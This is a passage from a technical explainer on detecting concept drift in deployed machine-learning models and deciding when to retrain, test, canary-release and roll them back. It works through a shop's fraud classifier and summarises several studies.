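Another option is a proxy, an early outcome that predicts the final one. Sanderink scored the stock rankings on returns from part of the forecast period instead of waiting for it to end. On the failures studied, this raised an alarm a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slow average of the final outcomes. The shop could count customers' complaints or the first disputes. A proxy takes little effort to collect, but it can drift too. If fraudsters moved to cards whose owners rarely read their statements, complaints would fall while fraud rose.

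### False alarms and continuous watching

A more sensitive detector reacts sooner but raises more false alarms. Each false alarm takes up staff time or causes needless retraining. On the card transactions mentioned above, Dasari's ADWIN trigger used its entire retraining budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations. Checking more often also produces more false alarms. If the shop runs a daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the days are independent, it has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in 70 days.

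*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten error-monitoring detectors on 16 data streams, using default settings. ADWIN found the most drifts and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. DDM was slower but raised fewer false alarms. No detector was best on every measure, and most did worse on gradual drift.

A detector's false alarm rate also depends on the model it monitors. On one artificial stream, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM averaged one false alarm about every 238,000 cases with one type of classifier and one every 1,400 with another. At the shop's volume, that is one every 24 days compared with one every three and a half hours. A threshold that worked for the old model may therefore be wrong for its replacement.

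Detectors with access to the labels can still perform poorly. The table gives results from Cerqueira and colleagues for a gradual drift in which one class takes another's label. Recall is the share of drifts detected, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GMA | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| DDM | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| SEED | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| STEPD | 0.54 | 0.23 |
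| ADWIN | 0.27 | 0.05 |

GMA, a moving-average detector, found every drift because it raised alarms almost all the time. Even SEED and STEPD, the best detectors overall, raised about three false alarms for each correct one. Drift was harder to detect in these tests because the classifier kept learning and could recover before a detector had gathered enough evidence, although having every label immediately made detection easier.

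Sequential tests are meant for continuous watching. In one version, the shop keeps a score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 0.26/0.08 = 3.25 after each error and by 0.74/0.92 ≈ 0.80 after each correct prediction. As long as the error rate is 8%, the multiplier averages exactly 1:

0.08 × 3.25 + 0.92 × 0.804 = 1

Ville's inequality then guarantees at most a 1% chance that the score ever reaches 100, however often the shop checks it. But this version is slow to detect a failure that follows a quiet period, because the score sinks towards zero in the meantime. After 2,500 ordinary cases, it would need more than 1,800 cases at the higher error rate to reach 100.

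CUSUM, a method from 1954, solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The guarantee then applies to the average time between false alarms, which is at least a million cases, or 100 days, with an alarm level of one million. Model A's failure would raise the score to that level in about 95 cases, faster than DDM. Both guarantees assume a known ordinary error rate and independent errors, but fraud often comes in bursts. Solozobov describes newer sequential tests, by Prinster and colleagues, that adapt to mild covariate shift so that they can react to harmful changes without treating every change as harmful.

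Raising the CUSUM level to ten million would make false alarms ten times rarer and delay detection by only about 16 cases. With the full stream of week-old labels, those cases add two minutes to a seven-day delay, so the shop has no reason to tolerate frequent false alarms. If the shop instead relies on 50 hand-checked purchases a day, the first 95 cases take two days and the extra 16 add eight hours.

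## Deciding when and how to retrain

Once the shop knows that Model A has failed, it can train a replacement. It has to choose the data for the new model, decide when to release it, and judge whether the improvement is worth the cost.

### Where the ten days go

To retrain, the shop collects labels, chooses which past purchases to learn from, trains the model, tests it and releases it, usually to a small share of traffic first. Suppose that the three days after the wait for labels divide equally:

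| Step | Days after the drift | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the first labels | 0 to 7 | 12,600 |
| Collecting a day's labels and training | 7 to 8 | 1,800 |
| Testing | 8 to 9 | 1,800 |
| Releasing in stages | 9 to 10 | 1,800 |

Faster computers would help little, because even if the shop completed the last three steps in one day, it would still make 14,400 of the 18,000 extra errors.

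The choice of training window, the period the training data comes from, matters more. By day 8 the shop has labels for 10,000 purchases made since the drift, about 400 of them fraudulent if the fraud rate is 4%. If it trains on the last 60 days of labelled purchases, only one in 60 follows the new pattern, and the new model will mostly relearn the old pattern. If it trains on the new purchases alone, 400 frauds may be too few for a large model. Waiting another week would bring the total of new labelled purchases to 80,000 but allow 12,600 more errors. A sensible compromise is to release a model trained with extra weight on the new purchases, then retrain when more labels arrive.

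The test data should also come from after the drift, because older purchases would favour the old model. If the shop sets aside 2,000 of its 10,000 new purchases, it can easily tell a 92% model from a 74% one. But only about 80 of those 2,000 are frauds, so the shop can measure the share of frauds caught only to within about 10 points.

### Retraining as an investment

*Towards cost-sensitive adaptation* (Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl, 2015) treats each model update as an investment whose gain should at least cover its cost. Most earlier research on adaptive models assumed that a model should update as soon and as often as possible. The gain from an update is the old model's total loss minus the new model's, over all the cases until the next update. The cost consists of computing, labels, moving the data, and predictions that arrive late while the model updates. The return is the gain divided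 by the cost. To measure the gain, an operator keeps the old model running in the background and scores both models on the same cases.

Žliobaitė and colleagues used a chemical reactor as their test case, where a model estimated how active the catalyst still was from hourly sensor readings. Over eight months, updating the model after every reading gave the smallest errors, but updating it after every 54 readings gave the best return. They counted only computing costs and set the cost of labels to zero, although they note that manual laboratory measurements are often the scarcest resource in such a plant.

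The update with the best return is also not always the most profitable. An update that costs 1 euro and saves 100 saves ten times as much per euro spent as one that costs 1,000 euros and saves 10,000, but it leaves the shop only 99 euros better off instead of 9,000.

The shop can therefore subtract the cost from the gain. Suppose that training and releasing a model costs as much as 2,500 wrong decisions. After Model A drifts, the new model prevents 1,800 errors a day for the 60 days until the next drift, or 108,000 in total, so retraining is worthwhile. It would break even by preventing only about 42 errors a day, which is 0.42 points of accuracy. Retraining can therefore be worthwhile long before accuracy falls below the floor. If a new model could restore the four points Model B lost, the shop should retrain B too, even though B never failed.

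Slow, steady drift calls for a regular schedule. Suppose that each day adds r errors to the model's daily total, that retraining costs c errors, and that the shop retrains every T days. The average daily cost is then

c/T + rT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2c/r)

If accuracy falls by 0.1 points a day, r is 10 and the best interval is about 22 days, at a cost equivalent to 224 errors a day. Retraining every week would raise that to 392, and retraining every 70 days would raise it to 386. Label delay doesn't change the best interval, because each new model is ten days out of date on release, which adds 100 errors a day however often the shop retrains.

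### Forecasting the benefit

Real drift is less regular, so the shop has to predict how much a new model would help. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the total cost over a series of periods as

C = eN · (αR + Σ errorₜ)

Here N is the number of predictions in a period, e is the cost of a wrong prediction, R is the number of retrainings, and errorₜ is the error rate in period t. α is the cost of one retraining divided by eN, the cost of a period in which every prediction is wrong. For the shop, with periods of one day, α is 2,500/10,000 = 0.25.

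They prove that the best schedule over T periods contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained one period apart. If this limit is below 1, the operator should not retrain at all. The limit is loose for the shop. With the slow drift above, L is 0.001, and over 70 days the limit rules out retraining only if it costs more than about 47,600 errors. But a single retraining halfway through would save only about 12,500 errors, so it would not be worthwhile if it cost more than that.

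Their method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), makes the decision in three steps:

1. It records the error rate of each past model on each later period. A simple linear regression learns to predict these rates from the training date, the test date, the gap between them and the amount of change in the data.
2. It turns each prediction into a probability distribution, because a handful of past models gives only rough forecasts.
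3. It estimates the total future cost with and without retraining now. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost, a level that the cost should exceed only 5% of the time, is lower with retraining.

The table shows results on a dataset of Australian electricity prices, with costs in units of eN. CARA is an earlier cost-aware method. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) contrasts it with detectors whose false alarms trigger unnecessary retraining.

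| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Cost | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| ADWIN, sensitive setting | 1.2 | 3.32 | 1.2 | 2.39 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN, the adaptive-window detector, retrained equally often at both retraining costs because it ignores cost. UPF adjusted to the cost, but at the lower one it retrained less than half as often as the ideal schedule. Its advantage over CARA at the higher cost is doubtful. Neither CARA nor the ideal schedule retrained there, so their total costs should have been equal, but they differ by 0.10, presumably by chance. That difference is larger than UPF's lead over CARA, which is 0.09.

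Over the full range of prices, UPF had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA had a slightly lower cost on the seventh, flight delays. On the six, UPF's margin over the next best method ranged from about 0.1% on restaurant reviews to 18% on wildlife photographs.

A retraining rule that considers only total cost can also let accuracy collapse. Sadeghian and colleagues compared a cost-aware rule with a system that ignores retraining cost but can also alert a person or roll the model back. When retraining cost was low, the cost-aware rule did better on 10 of 13 data streams. At the highest retraining cost, the other system did better on five. On two of the remaining streams, the cost-aware rule almost stopped retraining. Its total cost there was far lower than the other system's, but its accuracy fell to 43% and 25%. A team that uses such a rule should therefore enforce a minimum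 accuracy separately.

### Schedule, threshold or detector

In the experiments by Regol and colleagues, a new model takes over in the same period in which the operator decides to train it. Dasari added a delay, during which the old model keeps making predictions, and a fixed budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream. The study's 3,933 runs compared three rules:

- Periodic retraining spreads the budget evenly over time.
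- Error-triggered retraining starts when the recent error rate exceeds a fixed threshold.
- Detector-triggered retraining starts when ADWIN raises an alarm.

In the main tests on artificial data, each stream had 10,000 cases with a drift in the middle, and a new model took between 11 and 520 cases to train and deploy. The table shows average accuracy after the drift when the model stayed fixed between retrainings.

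| Rule | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error-triggered | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Detector-triggered | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Periodic retraining was clearly best under abrupt and gradual drift. The reactive rules did better under recurring drift, where the pattern switched every 1,000 cases and a fixed schedule matched the switches only by luck. But that difference could be due to chance, and on a dataset of consumer loans, periodic retraining was best under recurring drift too.

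The reactive rules did worse mainly because they used their retraining budgets badly. The error threshold was only slightly above the normal error rate, so random fluctuations often crossed it. With fast deployment, the threshold rule used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none afterwards. Under gradual drift, ADWIN used only 30% of its budget because the error rate never rose sharply enough to trigger it. Dasari compared only accuracy, so the comparison did not count the retrainings ADWIN saved.

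Slow deployment raised the error-triggered rule's accuracy under abrupt drift from 49.3% to 71.7%. No new retraining could start while another was under way, which stopped the rule from wasting its whole budget early. At that speed it did at least as well as periodic retraining. This suggests that the rule's main weakness is reacting to errors without a limit. A team could use an error trigger with a minimum gap between retrainings and a regular schedule as a backup, a combination that Dasari leaves to future work.

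Slow deployment can also disrupt a retraining schedule. If each retraining takes 520 cases to complete but one is scheduled every 500 cases, the system skips every second retraining and uses only half its retraining budget. The shop's three-day process likewise limits it to one retraining every three days, unless it works on several models at once.

When Dasari let the model learn from every labelled case as it arrived, the choice of retraining rule hardly mattered. Accuracy on the artificial streams averaged between 77.1% and 77.4% for all three rules and for no retraining. None of the 54 comparisons showed a difference large enough to matter in practice.

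These results come from one type of model, a linear classifier, and from labels that arrived immediately after each prediction. In the shop, the first labels arrived on day 7, so continuous learning could not start before then. It could save at most the three days of retraining and release, which accounted for 5,400 of the 18,000 extra errors, and only if the shop stopped testing each version before using it.

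Dasari also chose datasets where drift harmed performance. The screening excluded three of five real datasets, including the card transactions, whose features shifted without a consistent fall in performance. Only 3.5% of those transactions were fraudulent, which made the error record erratic and explains ADWIN's many false alarms. Retraining rarely might have been the best policy on such data, but the main experiments could not show this.

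### An agent that schedules updates

Label delay is the condition that matters most to the shop. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) tested it with a program that learns by trial and error when to update a model. After each batch of 200 flights, the program either waits or updates a classifier that predicts late arrivals. It gets a reward for better predictions and a penalty for each update and the time the update takes.

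| Rule | Batches followed by an update | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 1.6% | 0.207 | 50.6% |
| Every 10 batches | 9.9% | 0.172 | 50.9% |
| Drift threshold | 11.5% | 0.155 | 50.0% |

F1 combines the share of late flights found with the share of warnings that were right. The agent had the highest F1 with the fewest updates, and it also beat a fixed schedule that made about as few updates. As in Dasari's results, a schedule did better than a threshold, although the threshold's scores varied so much between runs that the difference means little. The two sets of results differ on whether a reactive rule can beat a schedule.

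The evidence for the agent is weak, however. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on late and punctual flights, was close to the 50% expected from guessing. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so a program that called every flight late would have an F1 of about 0.30, higher than that of any rule in the table. The table also does not show whether updating helped, because the row for a model that was never updated contains only zeros. Even a model that gives every flight the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

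The agent's F1 did not fall when labels arrived up to ten batches late. It was highest at the longest delay, when the agent made fewer updates. Ten batches are 2,000 predictions, which the shop makes in less than five hours. The shop's seven-day delay covers 70,000 predictions, so neither study tested a delay like it.

### Learning from each new case

Continuous updating is called incremental learning. After each labelled case, the algorithm moves the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that case. In a very simple model, a running estimate p of the fraud rate changes by η · (y − p) after each purchase, where η is the step size and y is 1 for a fraud and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.0001, the estimate closes half the gap to a new fraud rate in about 6,900 purchases, or 17 hours of traffic. A larger η would make the estimate adapt faster but also make it noisier.

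The same process erases what the model learned earlier. After 70 days, old purchases have practically no influence on the estimate. When a neural network loses earlier abilities through new training, this is called catastrophic forgetting. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, explain that forgetting is harmful when new data add to what the model knows and useful when they contradict it. If the shop opens in a new country, the model should keep its knowledge of the old ones. If fraudsters take over previously safe accounts, it should forget that those accounts were safe. Research on data streams mostly aims at fast adaptation, while research on continual learning mostly aims at keeping old knowledge. Cossu and colleagues argue that real systems may need both.

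In *Recall or Relearn?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied recurring drift in pretrained networks that adapt without any training. The network reads a set of labelled examples along with each new case, and the operator updates it by changing the examples. When an old pattern returned, accuracy over the next five batches was between 17% and 51% if the set held only recent examples, and at least 99% if it held stored examples of the old pattern.

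Emptying the set after each detected drift was alone enough to bring accuracy to between 81% and 88%, because the network relearned some patterns from only 50 examples. Others took more than 1,000, so stored examples help most with patterns that are slow to relearn. Each stored set must also contain only one pattern. When Wu and colleagues shifted the boundaries of the stored sets so that some mixed two patterns, the average accuracy went from 3.1 points above that of emptying the set to 3.7 points below it. The shop could store last December's purchases for next December, but it would have to separate them from purchases that followed another pattern.

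### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation tries to avoid the wait for labels altogether, by adjusting a model on the unlabelled cases it receives. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, describe a common version for image networks:

1. The network predicts a batch of images.
2. The algorithm computes the entropy of each prediction, −Σ p · ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to each class. Entropy is high when the network is unsure. It is 0.67 for a 60/40 prediction and 0.20 for 95/5.
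3. The algorithm changes a small set of parameters, which rescale the signals inside the network, so that the entropy falls.
4. The network uses the new parameters for the next batch.

The method makes the network more confident in the answers it already ranks highest. This helps if most of those answers are right, for example when a camera's images become noisy but a dog still looks more like a dog than a cat. It can't correct concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. If fraudulent orders now look like those of loyal customers, the classifier accepts them with high confidence, and lowering the entropy won't change those predictions. The shop therefore can't use test-time adaptation in place of labels.

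Niu and colleagues also found that adapted networks got worse on undamaged images. They reduced this forgetting by penalizing changes to the parameters that matter most for those images. Skipping the images the network was most uncertain about also helped, since learning from them made it less accurate.

Over longer periods the damage can be much greater. Many methods use a second copy of the network, the teacher, whose predictions serve as labels for the copy that adapts, the student. After each step the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

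new teacher = 0.999 · old teacher + 0.001 · student

The original network's weight in the teacher halves every 693 steps and is below 1% after 5,000. If the student learns from a wrong label, the error passes into the teacher, which then produces worse labels for the student. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) compares this moving teacher with a fixed one. The table shows average accuracy on photographs with artificial damage such as noise and blur, for two ways of training the student.

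| Method | Standard test | Same test repeated 20 times | Long changing stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Consistency training, moving teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Consistency training, fixed teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Contrastive training, moving teacher | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Contrastive training, fixed teacher | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

Every version improved on the unadapted network on the standard test, but both versions with a moving teacher ended up far below it on the long stream. A method can therefore look safe in a short trial and still severely degrade a model that stays in use.

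A fixed teacher prevents most of these collapses, but it limits how far the student can adapt. One complete method, CoTTA, was 52.8% accurate over 20 repetitions with its moving teacher and 35.4% with a fixed one. But with the moving teacher, it misclassified more and more of the images that the original network had classified correctly. In a related test of CoTTA, a slower-moving teacher gave higher accuracy than a fixed one after 20 repetitions but much lower accuracy after 100.

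Another remedy is to return the network to its original state periodically. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that any model that trains on its own noisy predictions eventually collapses, so resets help whatever the method. The results with a fixed teacher suggest that this claim is too general, at least for runs of the lengths tested. A fixed schedule typically resets the model every 1,000 steps. *RDumb++* (2026) points out that such a reset may come too early and discard useful adaptation, or come after the model has collapsed. An operator who eventually receives labels can compare the adapted model with the original and reset it when it performs worse.

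### Training on the results of its own decisions

A deployed model also influences the data for its successor. A video platform, for example, shows people the videos that its model expects them to watch, so they watch those videos more. If the platform retrains on the new viewing times, the model may learn from its own influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses this loop. Let s be the part of the viewing time that does not depend on the model, such as the effect of a video's quality, and let b be the strength of the model's influence. With a penalty d on large predictions, each retraining gives

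new prediction = (s + b · old prediction) / (1 + d)

If b is 1.2 and there is no penalty, each retraining moves the predictions 20% further from their stable point. With a penalty of d = 1, the distance shrinks by 40% each time, and the predictions settle at s/(1 + d − b) = 1.25s. These predictions are too high but still rank the videos by quality. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty produces this result however strong the model's influence is, as long as s is not zero.

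The ranking is safe only if the model influences all videos equally. Suppose one video has s = 1 and b = 1.2, while a better one has s = 1.2 but gains nothing from promotion, so b = 0. With d = 1, the predictions settle at 1.25 and 0.6, and the worse video ranks higher.

The proof also requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the training data with its outcome. Fraud detection often breaks this condition. If a shop blocks a purchase, no chargeback can follow, so the shop never learns whether the purchase was fraudulent. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they reject. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on accepted cases alone can produce errors as large as the model allows, even if the world never changes.

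In their example, 90% of applicants are of type −1 and 10% are of type +1, and all of them would repay. The model has one parameter θ, between 0 and some maximum, and accepts an applicant if θ times the type is at least zero. Any θ above zero therefore rejects everyone of type −1. With complete data, retraining would set θ to 0, which accepts everyone. But the lender sees repayment outcomes only for type +1, who all repay, and a larger θ fits them better. Retraining therefore pushes θ to its maximum, and the lender keeps rejecting 90% of applicants without learning that they would have repaid.

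Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming that rejected applicants have the worst plausible chances of repaying. They assume that similar applicants have similar chances, so each accepted applicant narrows the plausible range for similar rejected applicants. In a simulated lending market with 400 rounds of retraining, this method came closer than any rival to the model that complete data would have produced. Reusing data from earlier rounds barely improved a model trained only on accepted applicants.

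The method requires an estimate of how quickly the chance of repayment can change from one applicant to the next, and data on accepted applicants alone is not enough to provide it. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this by accepting a few applicants at random. The shop could similarly approve a few of the purchases it would normally block. Suppose it blocks 1,000 purchases a day, 300 of them fraudulent. If it approved 20 of the 1,000 at random, it would let through about six more frauds a day and gain 140 labels a week for purchases whose outcome it would otherwise never learn.

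## Releasing a retrained model and rolling it back

A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces. The shop can limit this risk by trying each new model on a small share of purchases (a canary release) and by returning to the old model if the new one does badly (a rollback). Both safeguards take time, and Model A makes 1,800 extra errors for each day that a good replacement is delayed.

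### How retraining can do harm

A new model trained on few labels learns patterns that appear in the sample only by chance. For example, a pattern shared by a dozen of the shop's first 400 labelled frauds may be a coincidence.

The recent data may also reflect a temporary pattern. Suppose a weekend sale brings in many large orders from new customers, nearly all of them genuine. A model retrained on that weekend would learn to treat such orders as low-risk and would approve too many fraudulent ones after the sale. Corrupted inputs cause a similar problem. If a fault makes the payment system send amounts in cents, a model retrained on those amounts fails once the fault is fixed.

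*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study of hospital records in which repeated updates could raise the number of false alarms while AUROC, the usual score, looked stable. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes another way updates can do harm. If a model's warning leads doctors to treat a patient in time, the predicted outcome doesn't happen, and updating the model on such cases may remove the signal that made the warning useful.

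### Telling a fault from drift

Faults and drift both raise the error rate, so a team has to check how its data arrived to tell them apart. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If the software fails to match users to their listening records, it fills in zeros, and those users appear to have stopped listening. Importance weighting estimates the model's F1 on the assumption that any such shift comes from the users themselves. The estimate was off by 0.01 when users had in fact become less active, but by 0.16 when a matching failure had zeroed the activity of half of them.

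The paper lists records that can expose such faults without any labels. In the shop, they would work like this:

| Record to check | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of missing values, before the software fills them in | A field has stopped arriving |
| Share of failed matches between tables | Customer histories are not reaching the model |
| Age of the stored customer summaries | The nightly update did not run |
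| Delay in processing new purchases | Counts of recent orders are too low |
| Output for the same raw input, before and after | A conversion has changed, such as euros to cents |
| Version of the data-processing code | Some purchases pass through new code |

If the records show no fault, drift is more likely but not proven, because the records cover only the steps that engineers thought to log. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that many severe incidents begin with changes in upstream data.

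Diagnosing a failure can take longer than repairing it. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot (Cloudflare, 2025). On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of the file that lists the model's features, which pushed it over a fixed limit and crashed the software that read it. The database produced a new file every five minutes, some good and some bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the team suspected an attack. An automated test detected the problem within three minutes of the first errors, but the team needed about two hours to become confident of the cause. Most traffic flowed again after three hours, once engineers had restored an earlier version of the file. Some customers still used older software, which did not crash but gave every request a score of zero,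 so those who blocked bots turned away genuine visitors.

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the root cause before retraining, and a rollback plan for every update.

### Canary releases and shadow tests

Canary releases come from general software engineering. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) describes canary releases of models, in which operators give a new model to a limited number of users and withdraw it if it does harm. In a shadow test, the new model receives live cases but nobody acts on its answers. The terms overlap, because *TensorFlow-Serving* (2017), a paper on software for running models, uses "canary" for copying a sample of requests to the new version while the old one still answers them all.

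Uber runs shadow tests for more than 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning. A model that passes starts with a small share of traffic, and the platform automatically returns to the last good version if error rates, response times or processor load exceed set limits.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out that a rollback may have to restore the feature definitions and data transformations that the model depends on, as well as the model itself. If the shop's new classifier expects amounts in cents and the old one expects euros, the shop has to switch the conversion back too.

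### A system of gates, alerts and rollbacks

Sadeghian and colleagues combined these practices in a set of automatic rules called RAR, for Retrain-Alert-Rollback. RAR counts time in steps of one prediction each. In the main tests, labels arrive 800 steps late. It retrains only if three conditions, or gates, hold together:

1. A drift detector has raised an alarm.
2. At least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels. The window starts at the estimated beginning of the drift and covers up to 2,700 cases.
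3. The model's recent accuracy is at least 5 points lower than before the drift. The "before" period ends 200 steps ahead of the estimated start, to keep drifted cases out of it.

If the detector has raised an alarm but another gate fails, RAR alerts a person, keeps the old model and monitors for smaller drops in accuracy. It can retrain later, when the missing labels arrive. A large drop in accuracy can also trigger an alert without an alarm from the detector.

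Every retrained model then goes through a canary release in two stages. It first receives one case in five, until 300 of those cases have labels. It then receives every case until 600 have labels, while the old model runs in the background for comparison. Let a be the number of cases that only the new model got right, and b the number that only the old one got right. The new model permanently replaces the old one if

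(a − b) / √(a + b) ≥ 1

If, on 60 of the 600 cases, exactly one of the two models was right, RAR accepts the new model only if it was right on at least 34 of those 60. Otherwise, RAR discards it and keeps the old model.

RAR rolls back during either stage for any of these reasons:

- The new model's accuracy is more than 3 points below the old one's.
- The inputs look corrupted for several checks in a row, for example because a feature is stuck at one value or its average is more than three standard deviations from normal.
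- The new model does worse than always predicting the most common label.
- The labels do not arrive before a deadline.

After a drift that reverses the right answers, a good retrained model disagrees with the stale one on almost every case, so strong disagreement alone is not a reason to reject the retrained model.

After a rollback, how long RAR waits before retraining depends on what caused the rollback. If the cause was corruption, RAR blocks all retraining until 200 consecutive cases have clean inputs, or for at most 5,000 steps, because any new model would learn the fault. If the cause was a poor model, RAR waits 1,500 steps, but it can retrain sooner if accuracy has collapsed, the inputs are clean and enough labels are available. Using a single long wait for both causes could leave the system unable to respond to real drift that followed a brief fault.

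### The length of a repair cycle

Let D be the time the detector needs, τ the label delay, W the size of the training window, W₁ and W₂ the labelled cases that the two canary stages require, and p the share of cases that the new model receives in stage one. A full repair then takes about

L ≈ max(D, τ + 0.7 · W) + (τ + W₁/p) + (τ + W₂)

| Part of the cycle | Calculation | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering labels | 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 | 2,690 |
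| Canary, one case in five | 800 + 300/0.2 | 2,300 |
| Canary, all cases | 800 + 600 | 1,400 |
| Total | | 6,390 |

The canary stages take 3,700 steps, more than half of the total. Detection lengthens the cycle only if it takes more than 2,690 steps.

If drifts come faster than once per cycle, RAR cannot finish one repair before the next is due. In one test stream the pattern reversed every 2,253 steps, so the pattern the new model had learned was gone before its canary release began, and the pattern reversed again before the release was complete. Gate 3 was also unreliable there, because the "before" period covered several patterns. Its estimate of the earlier accuracy was off by 31 points, six times the drop the gate is meant to detect. On that stream, RAR scored slightly worse than never retraining.

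The label delay enters the formula three times. Suppose the shop replaced its two days of testing and staged release with RAR's canary. The new model is ready on day 8. If it gets one in five purchases, it handles 300 in under four hours, but their labels take another seven days. Until then, overall accuracy is 0.2 × 92% + 0.8 × 74% = 77.6%, still below the floor. The failure lasts about 15 days instead of 10 and causes 24,700 extra errors instead of 18,000. Investigators could avoid most of this wait by checking the 300 purchases themselves, which would take about 25 hours of work.

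### The test on 13 streams

Sadeghian and colleagues tested RAR on eight public data streams, such as electricity prices and flight delays, and on five more that they made by adding drift or corruption to real data. They compared it with six other policies:

- never retraining
- retraining every 2,700 steps
- retraining at every detector alarm and releasing the model at once
- retraining at every alarm, with the two-stage canary
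- sending alerts without ever retraining
- retraining at an alarm only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost

The researchers scored each policy by its net utility, which was its number of correct predictions minus the penalties for its actions. They expressed the penalty for a retraining as a number of wrong predictions. The penalty for an alert was 5% of that number, and the penalty for a rollback was 20%.

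The results did not support their prediction that RAR would never do meaningfully worse than the simpler policies, and would do much better when labels were scarce, retraining was heavily penalized or inputs were corrupted. When a retraining was penalized as much as one wrong prediction, regular or alarm-triggered retraining had the best score on every stream, although on one stream without drift it only tied with policies that did nothing.

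At higher costs, RAR beat regular retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and no retraining simultaneously on four streams, each within a limited range of costs:

| Stream | RAR minus regular retraining, at cost 1 | RAR minus alarm-triggered retraining, at cost 1 | Costs at which RAR beat all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, brief corruption followed by drift | −387 | +207 | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover, original data | −19,565 | −28,792 | 146 to 1,706 |
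| Forest cover, added gradual drift | −21,929 | −28,020 | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity, added abrupt drift | −2,467 | −1,225 | 237 to 961 |

At least one of the retraining policies did better than never retraining when the cost was below these ranges, and never retraining did better when the cost was above them. The researchers had originally planned to test costs only up to 5, far below every range in the table. The ranges also depend on how many predictions each new model makes. The shop's cost of 2,500 wrong decisions is above all four ranges, but retraining is clearly worthwhile there because one new model prevents 108,000 errors before the next drift.

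The formula for the repair cycle predicted fairly well where RAR would do badly. Drifts came too fast for RAR on four streams, and at a cost of 1 it lost to alarm-triggered retraining on three of these and roughly tied on the fourth. RAR had enough time on the other three streams and won on two of them. However, seven streams is a small sample, and one of the two wins became a loss when the researchers switched to another type of classifier.

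### Why the safeguards often cost more than they saved

When the researchers removed the canary from RAR, its score at a cost of 1 rose on 11 of the 13 streams, stayed the same on one and fell on one. Removing the canary also disables rollback, so this result reflects the loss of both safeguards. Alarm-triggered retraining also scored higher without the canary on 11 streams.

The canary delayed good models and rejected others that would have helped. On the forest-cover streams, RAR retrained about 60 times per run with the canary and 99 times without it, and the extra retrainings helped. A test on 600 cases can reliably detect only differences of about 2 to 3 points, and those cases may not resemble the next 10,000. RAR also keeps the old model when the result is unclear, which is a poor choice if the old model has already failed.

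A simple calculation shows when a canary should pay. Suppose a good new model prevents G errors a day, a bad one adds B errors a day, and the shop recognises a bad one only when its labels arrive, with or without a canary. The first stage then holds back the same share of the good and the harm for the same number of days. It pays if the chance that a new model is bad exceeds

G / (G + B)

After Model A's failure, a good replacement would prevent 1,800 errors a day (G = 1,800). If a bad one would add 1,800 errors a day, a canary is worthwhile only if more than half of new models are bad. For a routine update that would prevent 100 errors a day, it is worthwhile if more than about 5% are bad. A canary is therefore more useful for routine updates than for emergency repairs, unless a bad release could do exceptional damage.

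RAR also failed the test meant to show the value of rollback. In this stream of flight data, the researchers changed the units of some values and deleted others, subtly enough that RAR's input checks caught only 0.5% of the corrupted cases. After the corruption began, RAR rolled back a poor model in 22 of 30 runs. It still made about 26,000 fewer correct predictions (nearly 5% of all cases) than alarm-triggered retraining, and about 23,000 fewer than regular retraining. This was partly because RAR starts training as soon as 70% of the labels are in, so it trained on up to 30% fewer examples.

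The design of the stream probably favoured retraining as well. The corruption lasted until the end of the data, so a model trained on corrupted inputs never had to handle clean ones again. In practice, somebody usually repairs the fault, and such a model then fails on the clean inputs.

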